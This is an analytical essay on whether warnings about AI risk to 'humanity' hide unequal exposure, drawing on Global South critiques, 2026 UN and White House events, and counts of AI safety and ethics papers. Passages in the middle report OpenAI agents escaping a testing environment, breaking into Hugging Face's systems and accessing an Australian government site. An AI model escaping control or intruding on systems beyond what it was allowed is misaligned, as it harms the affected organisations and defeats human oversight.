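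In "The Gentle Singularity" (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicts that people in the 2030s will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, all pleasures that people in most societies would recognize. He also imagines a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago who looks at what "many of us" do and thinks the jobs are fake, because we already have plenty of food and luxuries. "Us" here refers to people with office jobs and enough to eat. The essay places subsistence farming in the past, though many people today still live mainly on what they grow.

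Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill set a much higher standard in "No Easy Eutopia", also from 2025. They describe a world of happy, free people who belong to many cultures, live at peace and have restored the natural environment. They argue that even this world might achieve only a small part of the possible value, for instance if the correct view of population ethics called for far more people. Their imagined society is more varied than Altman's and less tied to the habits of rich countries. But on their view, its inhabitants could be content with their lives and still have missed most of what mattered, by a standard that those inhabitants may not share.

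## Who is exposed to AI risk and who decides about it

While Bostrom and Ord look mostly to the distant future, two doctoral students, Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale, wrote in 2021 about what AI was already doing to people in the Global South, roughly the poorer and formerly colonized countries. *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, written for the AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the social effects of AI, argues that Southern populations already face military, economic and environmental risks "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those in existential-risk writing. Singh and Vale add that researchers in rich countries largely set the agenda, so limited money goes to dangers such as runaway superintelligence.

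### Three cases from 2021

The military case concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Singh and Vale say that mostly rich countries operate these weapons, while the people harmed are mostly in poor countries. They cite American and Israeli operations in the Middle East and Africa, and reports of civilian deaths going back to 2012. But the 2012 report was about drones, and a person can make all the targeting decisions for a remotely operated drone, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The deaths show that weapons designed elsewhere killed people in poor countries, but not that AI chose the targets.

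Libya seemed to supply a clearer example. In spring 2020, forces of the UN-backed government drove commander Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reprints an account of the offensive that a United Nations panel of experts wrote a year later. The panel wrote that uncrewed aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

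The panel had not said that robots had killed people on their own, though some news outlets asked whether this had happened for the first time. A drone that can attack without a data link may still have had one, and the word "or" in the panel's text leaves open which weapon hit whom. The panel used the phrase "significant casualties" to describe losses of Haftar's air-defence systems, not his soldiers. The manufacturer denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an article from the UN's disarmament research institute, concludes that it is "impossible to say", partly because an autonomous drone looks like any other.

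The Libyan case also doesn't fit well into a division between North and South, since Turkey supplied the drones and a Libyan government used them. UNIDIR expected autonomous weapons to be used first by forces willing to tolerate unreliable ones, not by the rich states leading their development. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have also been trying out increasingly autonomous drones in Europe.

Singh and Vale's warning about the weapons themselves has held up better. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots joined in November 2026, cites growing reports that militaries are testing and deploying autonomous weapons. A News notes that public information still often leaves unclear how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

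The economic case is that automation in rich countries will end the outsourcing on which many people in poorer countries depend. Singh and Vale use call centres as an example, citing a Bloomberg report from March 2021. It said that companies had used chat and AI bots less than 10% of the time before the pandemic and almost 25% by then, and that the share could reach 35% by the end of the year. Bot use could rise that much without anyone losing a job if the number of customer enquiries also grew. In the Philippines, which Singh and Vale mention, outsourcing employment rose from about 1.3 million in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024, by the industry association's count. The collapse did not come as quickly as the essay suggested, though the jobs may not be safe, because language models have improved a great deal since then.

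The environmental case depends less on forecasts. Poorer countries supply many of the minerals in computers and receive much of the world's discarded electronics, and their environmental agencies often have little money, so more AI hardware will tend to do more damage there. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, based in Montreal and at Google, wrote that AI's carbon emissions were tiny beside those of construction and transport. Companies have built many data centres since then, and carbon figures don't answer the complaint anyway, because they leave out water pollution near mines and scrapyards.

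All three cases describe real or likely injustices, but none is nearly as large as extinction. Singh and Vale also argue from Bostrom's own categories. They say the result should count as a flawed realization if humanity avoided a hostile superintelligence in a way that led to ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations. Bostrom could agree if the misery were permanent, but if later generations lived well, he could class it as a passing loss, as he does with past atrocities.

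### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Singh and Vale say that whether a danger is existential depends partly on whom it strikes. They base this on work by three legal scholars in Copenhagen. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside source of danger, such as an earthquake. It threatens a city only if the city lies in an earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings or institutions would fail in a quake of that strength (vulnerability). The formula shows that people can reduce a risk by reducing any of the three factors, and that eliminating any one of them removes the risk. It is not meant for calculation, because nobody has units for vulnerability.

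The same reasoning applies to a diagnostic AI system with a hidden fault. A hospital that never buys the system is not exposed, and one that buys it is less vulnerable if it has enough doctors to check every result. The hazard can also differ from place to place. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, *Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024) points out that the data used to train and test AI systems underrepresent people from low- and middle-income countries. It reports that about 90% of people in Mozambique had no internet access, so an average household there generated no digital data.

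Liu and colleagues developed their account to draw attention to "boring apocalypses", their term for a civilization's decline through many small shocks that no one would call existential. They list growing inequality among the things that may increase exposure. But they largely accept Bostrom's definition of the outcome to avoid, and add ways it could come about. Singh and Vale instead change the outcome, from the ruin of humanity to the ruin of some populations. The formula does not justify that change, but it does support the more modest claim that a warning about "a risk to humanity" is incomplete without an account of how vulnerable and exposed different people are.

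Liu and colleagues make an exception for a few hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, it belongs in that group, and the only protection is to prevent it.

Jecker and colleagues apply the formula to AI more generally. They say that a culture of safety reduces the hazard, building safety into a system early reduces exposure, and preparing for crises reduces vulnerability. A government without an AI industry can prepare for a crisis, but the other two measures depend mostly on AI companies and the states that regulate them.

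### Three scenarios with the same expected deaths

An example with invented numbers shows when "we" is accurate. Suppose the world has 8 billion people, of whom 1 billion live in poor countries, and consider three scenarios:

- **Extinction.** There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a superintelligence kills everyone.
- **Famine.** There is a 1 in 10 chance that AI systems managing the food trade fail and cause a famine. It would kill 80 million people, 72 million of them in poor countries.
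- **Slow harm.** Faulty AI systems in hospitals and welfare offices are certain to cause 200,000 deaths a year for 40 years, half of them in poor countries.

Multiplying the chance of each scenario by its death toll gives the expected deaths. The last two columns show each person's chance of dying, assuming a fixed population.

| Scenario | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Risk per person in poor countries | Risk per person elsewhere |
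|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.1% | 8 billion | 8 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Famine | 10% | 80 million | 8 million | 0.72% | 0.011% |
| Slow harm | 100% | 8 million | 8 million | 0.4% | 0.057% |

The expected deaths are the same in every row, but only extinction exposes everyone equally, because a disaster that spared some people would not be extinction. Someone who warns that "we could all die" is describing exactly this scenario.

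A person in a poor country would be 63 times as likely to die in the famine as a person elsewhere, though a warning that AI threatened "humanity's food supply" would still be true. In the slow-harm scenario, the ratio is seven to one. The 200,000 extra deaths would also be hard to notice, since they equal about a third of one percent of the world's annual deaths.

A longtermist would object that the table leaves out future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse than the famine. Counting these generations would change how bad the scenarios are, but not who is exposed to them.

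People who are equally exposed to the risk can still differ in how much they stand to gain from AI. An investor in an AI company and a farmer in Chad both face a 0.1% chance of dying in the extinction scenario, but the investor expects to profit from the technology and the farmer may get nothing. If they both knew the odds, they could reasonably disagree about whether the risk was worth taking.

Many of the dangers that AI companies warn about would affect people unequally. A pathogen designed with the help of AI could infect people anywhere, but rich countries would probably get vaccines first. A permanent dictatorship built on AI would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, yet the dictator and his allies might live very well. So even among existential risks, the universal "we" is accurate only for extinction.

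### Does extinction outrank other harms?

Tegmark's remark that nothing else matters after extinction and Hinton's ranking of extinction above discrimination both compare how bad the outcomes would be. To reach a conclusion about what governments should do, the argument needs further premises:

1. Extinction would be worse than any other harm, because it would end every life and every chance of putting an injustice right.
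2. AI has more than a negligible chance of causing extinction.
3. People can lower that chance by acting now.
4. Where this work competes with work on present harms, it does more good.
5. Governments should therefore put preventing extinction first.

Tegmark's remark supports only the first premise, which few of his critics deny. The invented numbers show why the other premises matter. Suppose a government can afford either a programme on superintelligence or one on faulty hospital and welfare systems. The superintelligence programme would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, from 0.1% to 0.09%, and save 800,000 lives on average. The hospital and welfare programme would prevent a fifth of the slow harm and save 1.6 million lives. On these numbers, the government should choose the hospital and welfare programme, even though extinction would be much worse than the slow harm. If the chance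 of extinction were 1%, cutting it by a tenth would save 8 million lives on average, and the government should choose the superintelligence programme.

Richards and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction but call it extremely unlikely, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They argue that a machine would have no reason to get rid of humans until the whole economy was automated, and that each step towards that would give people an opportunity to intervene. They compare those who want to prioritize preventing extinction anyway with Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however small the chance of going there.

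The comparison with Pascal works against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but not against a calculation that uses 8 billion deaths or a person who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%. The argument about opportunities to intervene assumes that people will notice them and be willing to stop. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* describes how OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was very far from extinction, but it shows that developers can miss an opportunity to intervene.

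Critics have a stronger case when they dispute the premise about trade-offs. Richards and colleagues say that lawmakers and researchers have limited time, so making extinction a global priority would draw them away from problems such as surveillance and the effect of AI on workers. They add that the two aims can conflict, since restricting the release of open models might reduce the danger of a rogue AI but could also make the industry less transparent and help a few companies dominate it. Other measures serve both aims, such as research on detecting manipulative behaviour by AI systems. Richards and colleagues support some research on extinction risk from AI, and object only to ranking that risk with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

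Jecker and colleagues also say that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms, but one of their own sources gives little support to this. In 2023, the year of the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* polled 1,600 scientists about AI in research. Most were worried about immediate problems, such as researchers relying on patterns they did not understand (69%) and AI entrenching bias (58%). These scientists do not seem to have been distracted, though the poll does not show what governments were paying attention to. Looking at what researchers study would be a better test of the claim.

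Jecker and colleagues want people to weigh the risk of extinction from AI alongside present harms, the possible benefits of AI and other large dangers, such as nuclear weapons and drug-resistant infections. They assume that these other dangers are at least as likely as AI to become existential, but give no estimate for any of them.

### Who decided in 2026

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that AI "must be shaped by humanity, with humanity, and for all humanity". The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’* contrasts his speech with that of President Trump, who rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In Guterres's phrase, humanity both makes decisions about AI and benefits from it. Four events that autumn show who had a say in those decisions.

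| Event | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council briefing, 23 September | The 15 member states, the heads of three AI companies and the scientist Yoshua Bengio | Speeches and proposals |
| White House talks, 24 September | The United States and China | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents |
| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump and six American companies | Voluntary promises |
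| Weapons conference, 16 to 21 November | States that have joined the convention on conventional weapons | Two more years of work on an agreement |

Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that France convened the Security Council meeting and its foreign minister chaired it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei said AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" and asked for a ban on using it to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models and an international system for reporting serious incidents. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, answered that bodies like the Council should stick to sharing best practices. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador called for stronger regulation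 and international cooperation.

The Council's elected members in 2026 included poorer countries such as Somalia, where American drones have carried out strikes for years, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt. But only the five permanent members have a veto. Bengio attended as co-chair of a scientific panel that the General Assembly set up in 2025. The panel gives all member states access to expert advice but no power over AI companies.

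No other government took part when Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House. Before the meeting, U.S. and Chinese officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. The two countries, which together have about a fifth of the world's people, then agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions*. A narrower accord followed five days later. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit (2026) in *‘Robust Internal Control’*, but no court can enforce these commitments.

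Even a rich country can be exposed to decisions made elsewhere. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Access to defences can also depend on foreign developers. The head of Hugging Face told the Council that his company had used a Chinese model to fight off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

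A small group of decision-makers can still protect everyone if everyone is equally exposed. An agreement between the United States and China that prevented extinction would save Kenyans as well as Californians, and two governments can agree faster than 190. When exposure is unequal, the decision-makers' interests differ more from other people's. In the famine example, a government outside the poor countries would be paying to prevent a disaster that would mostly kill foreigners.

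Even when the risk is extinction, somebody has to decide how much of it is acceptable in return for the benefits of AI. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 Ipsos survey in 31 countries, in which 54% of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and 52% said these products made them nervous. People in mostly English-speaking countries were the most nervous and people in Japan, Korea and Eastern Europe the least, so no single attitude to risk could represent them all.

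MacAskill tries to speak for all humanity by asking readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, one after another, and to consider what they would then want people to do today. Jecker and colleagues reply that longtermism's main advocates, in the technology industry and effective altruism, are not diverse enough to represent everyone. A thought experiment can be good even if its author isn't representative, but this one requires readers to guess what matters to people whose lives differ from their own, and they could learn more by asking those people. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which Jecker and colleagues cite, found that more than a third came from the United States and Britain, and none from African or South American countries.

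Most governments have a say on autonomous weapons because the convention on conventional weapons is a treaty between states. In October 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries at the November conference wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an agreement instead.

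Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". Campaigners against present harms evidently find the word "humanity" useful too, though she also named civilians, the group most exposed. A group of government experts now has two years to draft an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can still block what 163 have asked for. Human Rights Watch blames the consensus rule for years of stalemate.

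## What counts of published research show about whose harm is studied

In November 2026 Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 research papers to see what AI safety researchers in general study, which Bostrom's papers cannot show. They found that AI safety papers had multiplied since 2020, and that none of the 2,182 they identified named Black communities in its title or abstract. They take this as support for Wynter's argument that Man stands in for humanity.

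### How Silva and Oduro sorted the papers

The papers come from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI) supplied 76.5% of them, three natural language processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) supplied 21.1%, and three conferences on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO) supplied 2.5%. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports.

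Each paper received one of four labels, according to its main focus. AI ethics included privacy as well as discrimination. AI safety was limited to highly capable systems and included work on how to interpret them. The reliability and explanation label covered efforts to make narrow or already deployed models more robust or easier to understand. All other papers were labeled general machine learning.

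Under a rule for borderline cases, papers on social bias in language models count as ethics unless they treat it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss a simpler, broader account on which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research, including a study of racist hiring software. They find that this account is in tension with how safety researchers and organizations talk about their field, so the narrower definition is probably closer to current usage. But the narrower definition classifies most research on race as ethics before any papers are counted.

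Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and say they rely instead on three measures that do not depend on the labels: how often safety papers mention race, which words authors use for racial harm, and where research on race appears. The first measure does depend on the labels, because moving bias studies out of the safety group removes the papers most likely to mention race.

A language model sorted the papers in two stages. It first labelled every paper from its title and abstract, keeping doubtful cases as ethics or safety, which left 8,374 papers. A newer version of the model then applied longer instructions to those papers. It dropped any for which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. It also recorded the methods, the kind of evidence, any harm to people and any treatment of race. Before coding the treatment of race, it had to copy out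 the phrase in the abstract that showed it.

### Three expectations and their results

Silva and Oduro derived three expectations from Wynter and named a result that would have refuted each. They do not mention registering these expectations publicly before looking at the data.

| Expectation | What would have refuted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety papers appear | A rise in such research at machine-learning and language conferences alongside safety | 55% of race-focused papers appeared at the three ethics conferences |
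| Safety researchers rely on measurements of models | Use of participants, deployed systems or audits at rates near those in ethics | About 1% of safety papers or fewer used each kind, against 5% to 10% of ethics papers |
| Researchers describe racial harm as bias, even when safety measures cause it | Abstracts that describe the harm in safety terms | 3 of 254 race-focused papers did so |

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). They overtook ethics papers, which numbered 1,213 in 2025. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 to 69 over the same years but stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research. Silva and Oduro conclude that research on racial harm did not move into the mainstream conferences as safety research did.

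In Silva and Oduro's totals, however, race-focused papers rose from 0.24% to 0.34% of all accepted papers, and 115 of the 254 race-focused papers appeared at machine-learning and language conferences. Silva and Oduro report the counts by year and by conference separately, so a reader cannot check whether the number at mainstream conferences rose, which would have refuted the first expectation.

The second expectation has much clearer support. Almost 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Three topics make up 72% of safety research: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, mainly concern control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

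Harm to people appears in 246 safety abstracts (11.3%) and 3,286 ethics abstracts (77.8%). Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset. Of the other two, one presents a method that interprets image generators and can also reveal bias, and one draws on Indigenous thought to discuss the control of highly capable AI. Ethics researchers also rarely name Black communities, doing so in 77 papers (1.8%), and more than half of all race-focused papers refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities".

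The most worrying finding for safety researchers came from the third expectation. Several papers in the sample show that safety measures, including toxicity filters and alignment training, can themselves harm speakers of African American English. The papers present this as an ethics problem, although the people who build the filters would need to know about it.

### Do the labels hold up?

Silva and Oduro repeated the coding on samples of papers with a model from a different developer. The table gives the share of labels on which the two models agreed, and Cohen's κ, which corrects that share for agreement by luck:

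κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Label | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics or safety, as opposed to neither | 98% | 0.89 |
| Ethics or safety is a main goal of the paper | 85% | 0.46 |
| Mentions harm to people | 85% | 0.70 |
| Focuses on race | 98% | 0.75 |
| Names Black communities | Almost 100% | 0.91 |
| Vocabulary used for racial harm | 96% | 0.46 |

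A κ of 0 means that the models agreed no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. For the main-goal label, the models agreed on 85% of papers and κ was 0.46. Chance agreement was about 72%, because most papers pass that check whichever model is used. A statistic less sensitive to lopsided labels gives 0.79. The figure for vocabulary is low for the same reason, since both models chose "ethics" for 230 of the 245 papers they compared.

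One of the two authors then judged 131 disagreements between the models and sided with the study's model in 96 of them (73%). In 18 of the 30 disagreements over whether a paper belonged in the study, the author found that the study's model had wrongly kept the paper, in some cases one that used "bias" in the statistical sense. The study's model also missed four papers that referred to Black communities, so the figure of 77 is a minimum.

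The main weakness is that a single judge, who knew what results were expected, settled disagreements between the models. Nobody checked the cases in which both models might have made the same mistake. Still, small errors would not change the central result. Allowing for sampling error alone, the 95% confidence interval for the share of safety papers that name Black communities is 0% to 0.18%, with the upper limit equal to about four of the 2,182 papers.

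### Does the silence show exclusion?

All three expectations held, but someone who knew these conferences and had never read Wynter could have predicted the same results. Machine-learning conferences favour experiments with measurable outcomes, and "bias" has been the usual word for racial harm in computing for years. Because these conventions and Wynter's theory lead to the same predictions, the results don't support one explanation over the other.

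An obvious alternative explanation is that technical papers seldom mention anyone. Of the safety papers, 37% describe no harm. Among interpretability papers, the largest group, only 2% mention harm to people. There is little reason for a short abstract about a model's internal workings to mention Black people or any other particular group. This explanation also fits the shortage of papers on catastrophe better than Silva and Oduro's does. If safety researchers were mainly defending Man against the catastrophes he fears, we would expect more than 28 papers about them.

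The 11.3% figure understates how often the research addresses harm to people, because the coding rules do not count catastrophic risk on its own or general references to "harmful content". An abstract that offered a way to prevent human extinction could be left out. So could a paper that tested whether a model would write racist abuse, if its abstract said only that the outputs were harmful.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many safety papers would name Black communities if safety researchers did so as often as various groups of ethics researchers. This estimate shows how much of the difference between the fields a technical style might explain.

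| Comparison group | Rate in that group | Expected safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| All ethics papers | 1.8% | 40 of 2,182 |
| Ethics papers at machine-learning and language conferences | 1.2% | 27 of 2,182 |
| Ethics papers that mention harm to people | 2.3% | 6 of the 246 that mention such harm |

The last row assumes that all 77 ethics papers that name Black communities also mention harm to people. Ethics researchers name these communities less often at the more technical conferences, which suggests that the setting matters. Limiting the comparison to abstracts that mention harm to people also cuts the expected number of papers by more than half, to six. But if the true rate were 2.3%, the chance of finding none would still be only about 0.3%.

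Style alone therefore does not quite explain the zero, but the sorting rule might. A study showing that a filter penalizes African American English is the kind of paper that would supply the missing six, and the rule puts it in the ethics group. The measure based on vocabulary avoids this problem, but an author who calls racial harm "bias" is using the standard term, which does not show that the author thinks the harm is minor.

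A better comparison would count how often safety abstracts name any particular group, such as children, women, hospital patients or Welsh speakers. If abstracts name all of these groups as rarely as they name Black communities, style is the more likely explanation. If they often discuss children but never Black people, exclusion is more likely. Silva and Oduro recorded named communities only for papers that focused on race, so their data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

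Researchers could also compare the full texts of papers that measure the same thing. For example, many authors measure how often a safety filter blocks harmless requests. An author who breaks those errors down by language and topic has the space and the method to break them down by dialect too. If authors regularly report language and topic but omit dialect, a terse style would not do much to explain the omission. Silva and Oduro plan to recode some papers from their full texts, which would make this comparison possible.

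A purely technical explanation would not rule out overrepresentation in Wynter's sense, however. For decades, car makers tested their designs mainly with dummies modelled on an average man. The engineers needed no opinion about women to do this, yet women suffered serious injuries more often than men in comparable crashes. The studies of African American English are better evidence of overrepresentation in AI safety than the count of abstracts, because they show that a measure meant to protect users in general works worse for some of them.

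The counts support the claim that few published safety papers study harm to Black people specifically. They don't show that the research fails to protect Black people, since a method that stopped a system from escaping human control would protect everyone the system could have harmed. They also don't show whether safety researchers think of Black people as part of humanity, because an abstract about a model's internals isn't evidence either way.

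### Who works with whom

Safety researchers might also overlook research on race because they rarely work with the people who do it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, mostly the same ones that Silva and Oduro used. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They linked researchers who had written a paper together, counting only the 4,564 with at least two papers in the set.

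Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field or the other. They found that 58% of the shortest paths between the fields ran through the best-connected 1% of authors, and they describe the links as fragile because they depend on so few people.

Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields, so the 83.1% figure probably leaves out collaborations involving them. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from the general structure of this network, in which a few authors write with many others.

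Their measure of distance gives firmer evidence of a divide. A chain of at most five co-author links connects 16.9% of pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so part of the distance reflects how scattered the ethics researchers are among themselves.

The study does not measure attention to race, and co-authorship misses people who read each other's papers without writing together. But it does make separation between researchers a plausible third explanation, besides style and exclusion. A researcher who never works with anyone who studies dialect may not think to test a filter on it. Roytburg and Miller propose shared tests that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. If safety researchers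 began reporting results by group once such tests were available, that would point to separation as the cause.

The two studies also define safety very differently. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers that appear in both. Among these, they had labelled 81.1% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27.3% of the safety papers as safety. They had put most of the other safety papers under reliability or general machine learning, where they did not code race, so it is unknown whether the zero would hold under a broader definition of safety.

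### Research outside the conferences

Conference papers may be a poor place to look for ideas about humanity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. That may be why Silva and Oduro found so few papers on catastrophe, and it means their sample leaves out much of the writing that uses the word "humanity".

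Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that people drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They examined how its members form and spread their ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Their opening example is a student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums at night. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organizations take the community's assumptions with them.

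*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct for the field. It draws on this study, which it describes as an ethnography, and highlights the community's close networks, shared jargon and reliance on reputation, along with the danger that its members will all come to think alike.

This research shows how a narrow idea of catastrophe could spread without anyone choosing to exclude other people's. But Ahmed and colleagues described one community and chose not to explore parallel ones, such as AI ethics, in depth. Most academic fields also have jargon and reputations, so the study doesn't show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Silva and Oduro sorted papers by topic, so it is also unclear how well the description fits the authors they counted. For example, a graduate student who wrote about bypassing a chatbot's safeguards in 2025 may never have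 visited the forums.

*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, covers writing much closer to Bostrom's. The reviewers looked for unstated assumptions in academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched the Scopus and Web of Science databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and irrelevant articles left 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

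Bareis and colleagues asked how the papers they reviewed define AI and risk, how they estimate time and probability, and what social and material conditions they discuss. Many of the papers compare machines with people as if the two were rivals, and many give events probabilities that nobody knows how to calculate. Bareis and colleagues found almost no discussion of social and material conditions. The papers tend to present AI as an autonomous agent that steadily becomes more capable, and seldom mention who owns the computers, who pays for them or where the chips come from. One exception compares runaway AI with a corporate market that already manipulates people in pursuit of profit.

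The review did not count references to race or to particular populations. It is still relevant to the universal "we", because a paper that leaves out owners, governments and supply chains cannot identify who causes the danger, and "humanity" can then be treated as the cause by default. The subject matter of these 81 papers is almost the opposite of that of the conference papers, but people in particular places rarely appear in either group.

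Bareis and colleagues go too far when they call some of this silence "strategic ignorance", which implies that authors gain something by leaving the subject out. A philosopher who asks whether a superintelligent machine could be controlled may omit chip factories because the argument does not depend on them. Bareis and colleagues also conclude that existential risks from AI are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritize. But showing that papers argue badly for a warning does not show that the warning is false. They concede that critics seem to publish outside the two databases, so their sample may make academic debate look more one-sided than it is.

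### Discrimination in company frameworks

The harms that companies agree to act on may matter more to the public than the harms that researchers mention in abstracts. Many leading developers publish frameworks that specify which dangerous capabilities would require them to add safeguards or stop work on a model. Silva and Oduro, drawing on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, find that these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discriminatory harm, so a model could systematically disadvantage Black people who apply for housing or jobs without reaching any threshold.

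They name two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

A company could reply that the frameworks are for sudden, irreversible disasters, while discrimination is already illegal in many settings and developers can correct it after release. But correction is not automatic. Silva and Oduro cite a health-care algorithm that was already in use when researchers showed in 2019 that it referred too few Black patients for extra care. A company can also include discrimination in its framework without treating it as equal to a biological attack, as NVIDIA does by requiring a review rather than a halt.

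Silva and Oduro suggest that the frameworks also influence research, because they determine which tests people build, and those tests affect which projects get funded and published. Their own counts give little support for this so far. Only 11 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about tests for dangerous capabilities, which the frameworks call for most directly.
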